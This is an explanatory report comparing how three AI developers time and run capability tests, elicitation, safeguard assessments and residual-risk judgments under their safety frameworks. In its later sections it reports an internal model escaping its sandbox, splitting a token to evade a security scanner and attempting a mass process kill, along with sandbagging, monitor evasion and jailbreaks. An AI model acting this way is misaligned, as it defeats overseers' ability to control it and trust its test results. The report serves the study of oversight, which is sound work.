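Suppose each company is preparing the same three products. The first is a new flagship model, clearly more capable than anything the company has released. The second is a small update to an existing model, with a few more weeks of training that make it follow instructions a little better. The third is a year-old model that until now has only answered questions. The company plans to give it a web browser and a command line, and to let it work unattended for hours.

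| Case | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | Automated tests before external deployment | Full assessment before the first external release | Published risk analysis on release, then inclusion in the next Risk Report |
| Small update | Usually no tests, unless capability has risen significantly | Short check after post-training; full assessment only if the improvement undermines the case for accepting the risk | Inclusion in the next Risk Report |
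| Old model with new tools | Tests if the tools make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable | No clear trigger | Inclusion in the next Risk Report |

All three companies would test the flagship around the time of release, although only OpenAI and Google explicitly require testing before release. Google has the most definite procedure for the small update because it checks for a change in capability, whereas OpenAI may just happen to notice one.

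An old model with new tools is the hardest case. Its weights have not changed, but it can now act on the world, and an attacker could hand it a whole task instead of asking for advice. OpenAI covers this case by listing "significant new features" among its examples. Google's checks usually follow a round of post-training, which has not happened here. Google could respond that its first assessment already tries to allow for the tools people are likely to build around a model. That works if Google foresaw the tools, which is harder for a model that stays in use for a year or more.

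Anthropic's policy would probably not require a separate analysis of the new tools, because an old model with a browser is unlikely to be significantly more capable than the company's best model. The next Risk Report would cover them, but possibly not for months. If Anthropic had launched the tools on July 16, 2026, the day after the coverage date, and published its next report six months after the August one, the first required account of the new risk would have come out in mid-February 2027, seven months after the launch.

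### What the timing rules leave open

None of these rules sets a minimum testing period, so a company could comply whether it tested for three months or a weekend.

The rules are also loose about which version of a model the company must test. OpenAI aims to test the "deployment candidate" but has no specific rule for training that continues afterwards. Suppose a company tests a checkpoint on March 1, keeps training and releases the result on April 1. Google's check after post-training is designed for this situation, but Google still decides whether the difference is material. OpenAI would have to retest only if it judged that the extra month of training had significantly increased the model's capability. Anthropic's policy does not address this case.

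Outside testers are guaranteed no advance notice of a release. OpenAI promises to work with them on deeper tests "when available and feasible", but doesn't say how long before a release they will get the model. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days, but they are reviewing a document, and the models it describes may have been on sale for months.

Companies already separate the models that need a full assessment from those that don't, and they could set a minimum testing period for the first group alone. A flagship may need weeks of study, but spending as long on a minor update would use up experts' time for little benefit. Anthropic's experience in 2024 also supports setting a minimum. Its deadline for finishing tests put pressure on their quality, and a guaranteed minimum would reduce that pressure.

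### The dispute over shortened testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some o3 testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the versions it released. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the finished models.

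*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news article, linked that month's revision of the Preparedness Framework to competitive pressure to deploy models quickly. OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because reasoning models could gain new abilities with less training than before, so better models were arriving more often and testing had to keep up. Slower "deeper dives" would periodically check that the automated tests were still sound.

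Automation works well for tests made up of written questions or coding tasks, which a computer can run and grade overnight. It does little to speed up a laboratory study with human beginners, or the work of an expert who needs weeks to learn how to get the most out of a new model. The automated tests also depend on these slower studies for their credibility. If new models arrive faster than OpenAI can complete the studies, it has to assume that a test validated on an older model still works on a newer one.

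A few days of testing can also be enough to find a dangerous ability, but not to rule one out. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better techniques may reveal more. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August finding that Astra might be at the Critical level rested on expert assessments and on evaluations run "over the past few days". OpenAI needed only a reasonable doubt to reach that conclusion, and it had about four weeks left before it introduced the model.

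Time pressure has affected the testing of Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. METR and the research group Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release in 2026. They found that it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while the earlier Opus 4.6 had found two. But *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the model's system card, describes the evaluations as "severely time-constrained".

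New models now come out so close together that the longer testing periods of the past would be hard to restore. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after introducing GPT-6 Astra, which is less than half the six months that testers had with GPT-4.

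## How capability tests are run and when a threshold counts as reached

A company testing a new model usually begins with quick automated tests and moves on to slower studies if the results are inconclusive. The frameworks describe these tests in some detail but give far less guidance on how to decide from the results whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

### Automated tests and deeper studies

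OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations" and their preset warning scores "indicative thresholds". OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous models that trigger a warning. Improving one often worsens the other. If 10 of a company's next 50 models cross a threshold, tests with a low cutoff score for warnings might flag 20 models, including all 10 dangerous ones, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. With a higher cutoff, the tests might flag only eight models, all of them dangerous. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall would fall to 80% because the tests would miss two dangerous models. In practice, the company can't calculate either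 figure without a more reliable way to tell which models are dangerous.

OpenAI's "deep dives", the laboratory studies and expert attacks (red-teaming) mentioned earlier, are meant to supply that better evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can request any other investigation it thinks useful, but OpenAI does not require it to. The group decides when to ask for a deep dive, even when automated scores suggest that a model may have Critical capability.

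Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, distinguishes rule-out from rule-in evaluations. A model that does badly on a rule-out test very probably lacks the dangerous ability, but doing well doesn't show that the model has it. Showing that takes a rule-in test, which has a higher bar and usually involves a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, which are cheaper to run.

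Rule-out tests stop being useful as models improve. One of Anthropic's tests used virology questions from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and Anthropic set the threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released with ordinary protections, exceeded that threshold. The test could no longer rule out the need for stronger protections in any new model, and exceeding the threshold clearly did not show that a model was dangerous enough to need them.

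Capability tests are stronger in biology than in chemistry. OpenAI has a single threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could score below OpenAI's biological warning levels and still be dangerous.

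### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Google's "early warning evaluations" test the specific scenarios in its threat models and estimate how close a model is to a threshold. Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level (CCL), which may combine test results with expert opinion and other information. The alert is supposed to go off if a model might reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer.

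The right size for the buffer depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. Suppose a score of 80% corresponds to a CCL, scores rise by four points a month, and Google runs a full assessment every five months. Scores could rise by 20 points between assessments, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 60%. If progress doubled to eight points a month, a model just under 60% could reach the CCL in about two and a half months, halfway to the next assessment. Google would then have to test twice as often or lower the alert threshold to 40%. Google lists both responses as options when its buffer looks too small, but its framework gives no figures for the buffer or the alert thresholds.

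When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it really is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans will center on safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan can include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable because a test can turn out to be easier than its designers thought, and a threshold that every model reaches is useless. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the alert was false, and it does so after seeing the score.

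### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one. OpenAI aims to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could extract. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings, and the best available scaffolds. A scaffold is software around a model that, for example, gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. The effort should also match the access OpenAI plans to offer. If it intends to publish the weights, its testers should fine-tune the model, because attackers will be able to do the same.

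When testing Opus 4, Anthropic gave it search tools and specialized biology software, let it reason at length in most tests, and rewrote the prompts after studying its failures. It also let the model try some tasks several times, which can raise a score a great deal. A model with a 22.5% chance of success on each independent try has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who can recognize a correct answer can keep asking until one appears, but a novice who can't tell good instructions from bad ones may follow the first answer and fail.

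Removing a model's refusals can also change what it can do. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the finished models scored higher than the "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic made by removing the safeguards. Testing only the helpful-only versions would therefore have underestimated the capabilities of the models customers were going to use.

The frameworks don't settle how much effort developers should put into elicitation, or drawing out a model's capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned spending 1% of computing power on it. In 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, and the same year it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic prompting techniques. Version 3.4 of the policy requires each Risk Report to present evidence about a model's capabilities but sets no standard for elicitation. Google tries to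 anticipate the systems people will build with its models, including the extra computing power those systems might use when running the models.

Outside AI research, Google tests conservatively because outsiders may work harder to draw out an ability than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect any outsider to put much more effort into that area than Google itself does. Google's own progress therefore gives it evidence beyond test scores. If its researchers, who have a strong incentive to speed up their work, have not managed to do so with the model, that suggests the model lacks the ability.

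OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on the model's ability, but some errors push scores too high. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that could browse the web during tests. If the model found the answers online, it would score well without solving the problems, which OpenAI calls contamination. The high score would be realistic in one sense, because an attacker could let the model browse too. But anyone with a search engine might have found the same answers, and OpenAI's biological threshold is about help beyond what older tools could provide.

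### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI's staff compile the automated results, and anything that affects their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can then find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI says the group may find that a model has not crossed the threshold when its scores are below the indicative thresholds, but does not require the group to find that a model with higher scores has crossed it. The group decides using its "holistic judgment".

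Anthropic's results for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 show how heavily the decision depends on that judgment. Anthropic had to decide whether each model might significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use biological or similar weapons. In the main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In two separate, long virology tasks, the model worked on its own.

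| Test | Limits that Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (improvement over the internet-only group) | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times; significant additional risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 (best of five attempts) | Below 50%: rule out; above 80%: rule in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 (success within five attempts) | Below 50%: rule out; above 80%: rule in | 72% | 63.5% |
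| SecureBio virology questions | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

The 2.53-fold improvement measured in the Opus 4 planning trial was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was sensible, because the measurement was very imprecise. The internet-only group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each give or take 13 points. At the extremes of those margins, the improvement could have been anything from 1.3 to 6.3 times. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range includes both of Anthropic's limits.

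Another problem with the upper limit was that a fivefold improvement on the internet-only group's 25% would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required 105% if it means the difference between the two groups' scores. With these participants, the trial could therefore help to rule the threshold out but could hardly have shown that a model had crossed it.

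Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in score on the first virology task, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks, which under Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 after considering its weaker result in the planning trial and the views of Deloitte's biosecurity experts, who found no improvement large enough to increase harm. These conclusions may well have been right, but someone who had only the preset limits and the scores could not have predicted them.

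### A score just below the threshold

A simpler example shows what the frameworks leave open. Suppose a model passes 45 of 100 tasks and the company has set its alert threshold at 50%. The 100 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks the company could have written, so the model's true success rate may be higher or lower than 45%. A standard formula gives the 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks:

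*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.45 ± 0.10

The interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so it includes the 50% threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score 45% or lower about 18% of the time. The company would need about 380 tasks to distinguish a score of 45% from the threshold at this level of confidence.

None of the three frameworks specifies what should happen next. At OpenAI, the score is below the indicative threshold, so the Safety Advisory Group could recommend no further action or order a deep dive. At Google, the score alone would not trigger the alert, although an expert's opinion might. Anthropic does not name the deciding tests in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size.

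A company could compare the threshold with the top of the score's confidence interval instead of the score itself. On a 100-task test with a 50% threshold, any score of 41% or more would then count as a warning. This would cause more false alarms, but the company could reduce them by adding tasks, which would narrow the interval. The company would therefore have a reason to measure more precisely. If it compares only the score, it faces no penalty for using a small, noisy test.

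Published intervals can also be too narrow. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI calculated them by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each problem. This captures how much the score varies between attempts at the same problems, but it does not fully capture how much the score depends on which problems are in the test. If a model always passes the same 45 tasks and always fails the other 55, resampling its attempts gives 45% every time and an interval with no width, even though the model might have scored 52% on another 100 tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its method can understate the uncertainty on very small tests.

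Neither kind of confidence interval accounts for weak elicitation. If a better scaffold would have raised the score from 45% to 51%, the model was already above the threshold, and repeating the original test would not have shown this.

### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have often dealt with this uncertainty by acting as though a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did so first, with Opus 4. When it released the model, Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required stronger protections for any model it had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, even if there was no proof that the model had reached it.

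These protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included tighter security for the model's weights and filters to block help with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, to prepare them early so that they would be ready before they were needed and it could start learning from their faults. It released Opus 4 with them while still studying whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if it did not. Anthropic also observed that the closer models get to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether they have reached it. A company that releases models quickly will therefore often have to decide how to release a model before it knows whether the model has reached the threshold.

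The decision led Ho and Berg to ask, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, how Anthropic had reached it and whether the companies' tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic was unsure how improvement in a test translates into real danger, and used a probabilistic model to make its best estimate. Most of the experts it surveyed thought tacit laboratory knowledge was important, but some thought people overstated it as a barrier. If the barrier is overstated, a written planning exercise is closer to the real threat than it looks, but otherwise a group could write an excellent plan and still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

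In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a browser and run code. OpenAI rated the product High for biological and chemical weapons although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that the model had this ability but thought releasing it without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

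The test scores alone do not explain the new rating. The analysis *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* found that the product performed much like earlier OpenAI models, such as o3, on the company's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI may have become less confident that models at this level were safe, or it may have thought the new tools added a danger its tests did not capture. Its stated reason, precaution, fits both explanations. The same analysis noted that this was the first time OpenAI's case for a release had depended on its safeguards. OpenAI then gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the same precautionary rating. In August 2026 it applied this reasoning at the Critical level, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity.

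The case for this practice is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate questions from biologists, whereas missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe. This argument is easiest to accept when the safeguards already exist, as they did for Opus 4. It is harder for a company to act on at the Critical level of OpenAI's 2025 framework. Doubt alone could stop a major project there, because the framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

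The practice also makes the ratings less informative, because "High" can now mean either that OpenAI has strong evidence of a dangerous ability or that it lacks strong evidence against one. Researchers tracking the growth of AI abilities need to know which. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has followed the practice "out of an abundance of caution", but it does not promise to do so every time. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained the rule for Opus 4. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for biological and chemical weapons.

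Anthropic handled doubts about automated AI research differently. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic kept its finding but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

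This compromise is useful when the required measure is a document, because a company can write one without settling the disputed question. It would work less well for a required delay.

### How test conditions change a score

The way a test presents its questions can affect a score near a threshold as much as sampling error or weak elicitation can. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured this for six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored evaluations. Gringras registered the main experiment's design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis after seeing the data.

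Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several model instances together. Each lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen to treat as practically no change. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

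Much of the effect seems to come from map-reduce changing the test itself. The questions were multiple-choice, but splitting them up usually removed the answer options, so the workers treated them as open-ended. Gringras compared the two formats directly in a smaller experiment with five models. Without the options, models scored 19.6 points higher for sycophancy and 4.8 points higher for bias on the same questions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test used for comparison, they scored 9.2 points lower.

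The MMLU result is the most relevant to capability thresholds because MMLU, like many dangerous-capability tests, measures what a model knows. The model in the example above was five points below the alert threshold, and a change of format could move a score by more than that without any change in the model. Companies can partly guard against this by keeping the format fixed and setting the threshold for that format, but they would still need to know which format better reflects what an attacker could do.

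The averages also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A company therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and use it to correct another model's score. It has to test each model in the setup people will use.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would distinguish the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very good. Gringras concludes that such a score should not decide whether a company releases a model, and the width of the interval supports that conclusion.

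The study is limited as evidence about the frameworks because it measured everyday behavior and did not test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model graded the open-ended ones, so part of the gap between formats may come from the grading. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for keywords, four of five exploratory findings would also have come out differently, some of them reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. The map-reduce result held up when Gringras left that model out, but no independent team has yet repeated the study with different software.

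### Models that recognize a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by deliberately giving wrong answers. Testers can easily see and remove refusals, but a deliberate mistake can look exactly like a lack of ability. This is a particular problem for rule-out tests, where failure counts as evidence of safety.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places a basic ability to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, in the lowest of its three loss-of-control tiers. A model in that tier can understand that it is being evaluated if prompted, and may subtly underperform when told to. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or by using a conservative upper bound for how well the model would have done without sandbagging. For example, if a model passes 45 of 100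 tasks and its reasoning suggests that it may have failed another 10 on purpose, testers could count those 10 as passes. The resulting score of 55% would cross a threshold of 50%.

The reliability of the upper bound depends on how well testers can spot suspicious failures. If a model hid its intention completely, they would have no reason to adjust the score. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will always be able to show that its models won't carry out sabotage, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence. By then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, including designing the tests and analyzing their results.

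### Failures that appeared only in use

Tests can also miss a danger because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model, trained to work on its own for very long periods, that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. When OpenAI let some of its staff use it under monitoring, the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

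In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a flaw, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

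In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

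These were failures of behavior as well as ability, but they matter for elicitation. Testers who stopped after half an hour would have concluded that the model could not escape the sandbox. The "highest settings" for such a model have to include enough time, which slows testing just as companies are releasing models more often. OpenAI's controls had a similar weakness because they checked each action separately, so a series of harmless-looking steps could still lead to a forbidden result.

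OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows the model's work throughout a task and can interrupt it. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out. The replays were imperfect evidence because OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly and the model might not attempt the same thing twice. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious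 circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, and that companies should combine testing with limited, monitored use before they widen access. This is good advice for failures that a company can correct, but it fits less well with the harms that the Preparedness Framework covers, which OpenAI selected because they are immediate or impossible to remedy. Even in the contest, OpenAI could not fully undo what the model had done. It quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the model's method, and they used it in a series of record-setting entries.

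## How safeguards are tested and remaining risk is judged

Once a company treats a model as having reached a threshold, it has to test the model's safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI's 2023 framework did this by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards in place, an approach OpenAI now calls "flawed". Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about dangerous biology before its safety training and refuses all 100 afterwards. Its score falls to zero, but someone who disguises the questions may still get the 80 answers. As the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains, safeguards mostly work when a tester asks directly, but users can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat them.

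### OpenAI's Safeguards Report

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately and collects the results in a Safeguards Report. The work has four steps:

1. List the plausible ways in which the proposed release could lead to severe harm.
2. Choose safeguards for each of them.
3. For each safeguard, choose a way to measure how well it works and an efficacy threshold, the result it has to achieve.
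4. Estimate the residual risk and note any important limits of the evidence.

The table shows part of a possible report on Heron, the hypothetical model from the first chapter. The thresholds are invented because OpenAI's framework gives no examples of them.

| Path to harm | Safeguards | Measure | Efficacy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner disguises questions about growing a pathogen | Refusal training and a filter on conversations | Hired experts attack the model | They extract no usable protocol in 500 hours |
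| A banned user returns under new names | Identity checks and monitoring across accounts | Testers open fake accounts | At most 2 of 50 accounts last a week |
| A customer with special access misuses it | Vetting and limits on use | Gradual release with close monitoring | Staff review every alert within 24 hours |
| A thief copies the model's weights | Encryption and limited staff access | Testers try to break in | They find no route to the weights |

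OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards, so a typical release should need few new ones and little new testing. This saves time, but a filter that worked with one model may work less well with a stronger one. The stronger model might decipher a coded request that the filter doesn't detect.

The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

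The safeguards a model needs depend on the area in which it reached High. In biology, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before external deployment. In cybersecurity, it also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. For automated AI research, it requires only security controls, so GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in that area did not, by itself, require any safeguards against misuse or misalignment. However, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response if such a model can also carry out long tasks without human direction.

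### Malicious users

For each known path to misuse, OpenAI must show at least one of three things: malicious users can't get the dangerous help, OpenAI will catch them in time, or the people with access won't misuse it.

The first claim is called robustness. OpenAI can train the model to refuse harmful requests, remove dangerous material from its training data, or train it to resist jailbreaks. To measure robustness, it can pay experts to attack the model and record what resources each successful attack took. It can also offer public rewards for jailbreaks or count those found after earlier releases. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, past counts probably reveal little about how a new model would withstand a skilled team that keeps attacking it. They might be adequate for a harm that becomes serious only when a hundred teams cause it, but one team with a biological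 weapon could cause a catastrophe.

The second claim, usage monitoring, allows for a model that sometimes helps with harmful requests, as long as OpenAI stops the user before the harm reaches an "unacceptable scale". Dangerous conversations are hard to find among so many harmless ones. Suppose 10 of a million daily conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. Reviewers would get about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine would be real. OpenAI's suggested measures therefore include how quickly human reviewers respond, as well as the monitor's precision and recall.

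Monitoring also adds computing overhead, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. Monitoring is most useful against harms that take time to build up, such as a long hacking campaign. If an attacker needs only one answer, an alert an hour later comes too late to stop them from getting it.

The third claim is trust-based access. OpenAI can verify customers' identities, limit how much they use the model, and prevent banned users from opening new accounts. To test this claim, its framework suggests only widening access gradually and watching for abuse, so most of the evidence comes after the first users have the model.

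### Misaligned models

For a model that might cause harm on its own, OpenAI lists five possible claims:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It has values that prevent it from causing harm.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out.
- Human or AI overseers would detect and stop it.
- It lacks the access it would need.

Again, one claim can be enough for a given path. The first claim will become harder to make as models improve. The claim about overseers is already harder to support, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

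OpenAI suggests testing the monitors against an AI agent trained to misbehave. It also suggests "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to bypass simpler, weaker versions of the real security controls. If the model fails to bypass these, the real controls should hold, unless it is hiding its ability.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the claims about values and instructions most. It argues that tests of behavior can't give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing harmful aims), because the model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. OpenAI's tests of Astra included a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. If a model did something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test of that size would have about a 5% chance of catching it.

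### Why a refusal rate is not a risk estimate

Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90% of harmful attempts. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The attacker therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Stopping 99% of attempts would reduce this to about 10%, but someone who made 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance. Stopping 90% of attempts is realistic for difficult tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations.

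Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose a test has 1,000 differently worded requests, and the model always refuses 900 and always answers 100. Its refusal rate is 90%. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it ten times has a 10% chance of success. Someone who tries ten different wordings has about a 65% chance, and someone who has seen a working one online succeeds immediately. Attackers can also learn from each refusal. But if each attempt did have an independent 10% chance, a company that closed accounts after three refusals would reduce the attacker's chance to 27% per account.

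Layers of safeguards can fail together. Anthropic's 2024 plans described four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out layers that begin with closed-off research environments and continue after release. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter stops 90% of the rest. Only 1% get through, and an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. But a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If the filter stops only half of the remaining requests, 5% get through and the attacker's chance rises to about 40%. Developers therefore need to test the layers together as well as separately.

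Even a perfect measurement of how often jailbreaks succeed would not reveal the risk. That also depends on how many people try and how much the model's help improves their chances:

added attacks per year = serious attempts × chance of getting the help × increase in the chance of a successful attack

If 20 groups attempt an attack each year, 65% of them get help from the model, and that help raises their chance of success by one percentage point, the model adds an average of 0.13 successful attacks a year, or about one every eight years. With only two groups, it adds about one every 77 years. A company can measure the refusal rate in a day, but it may have almost no evidence about how many groups will try.

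### Google DeepMind's residual risk assessment and safety case

Google carries out a residual risk assessment for any model that reaches a Tracked or Critical Capability Level. Its staff develop safeguards, test them through automated tests and red-teaming, and improve them in repeated rounds. For misuse, the assessment can consider:

- how well the safeguards resist attack;
- how likely misuse and failed safeguards are, how much harm they could cause, and how the model's abilities might improve after the assessment;
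- how widely Google plans to release the model;
- what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them;
- how often people have tried to misuse models at this level, and how serious those cases were.

This comes closer to estimating risk than a refusal rate does, because it includes the number of attempts and the harm they could do. But all of these factors are optional, and Google doesn't specify how to weigh them. Google may accept weaker safeguards if misuse has been rare, so the record of past misuse needs particular care. A kind of attack that happens once every 20 years on average would be absent from a two-year record about 90% of the time.

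If a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google adds a safety case, which it defines as an "assessable argument" that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. In a safety case for its biological threshold, Google might argue that a release would not noticeably increase the chance of an attack because attackers with modest resources cannot reliably get past the safeguards and Google fixes new jailbreaks before they spread. Attack tests would support the first claim, and records of repair times would support the second. A reviewer could then challenge a particular step instead of accepting or rejecting the company's overall impression.

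Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and the method is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Since safety cases can't rule out unknown dangers, they may create a false sense of safety. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It nevertheless wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, so developers would have to make part of the safety argument well before release.

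Google must find the residual risk acceptable before an external deployment. For automated research and misalignment, but not for misuse, it must also do so before high-risk internal deployments. At its lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, Google can also accept a model it judges "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Rare behavior is a problem for that judgment, as it is for OpenAI's claims about a model's values.

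### Anthropic's "strong argument"

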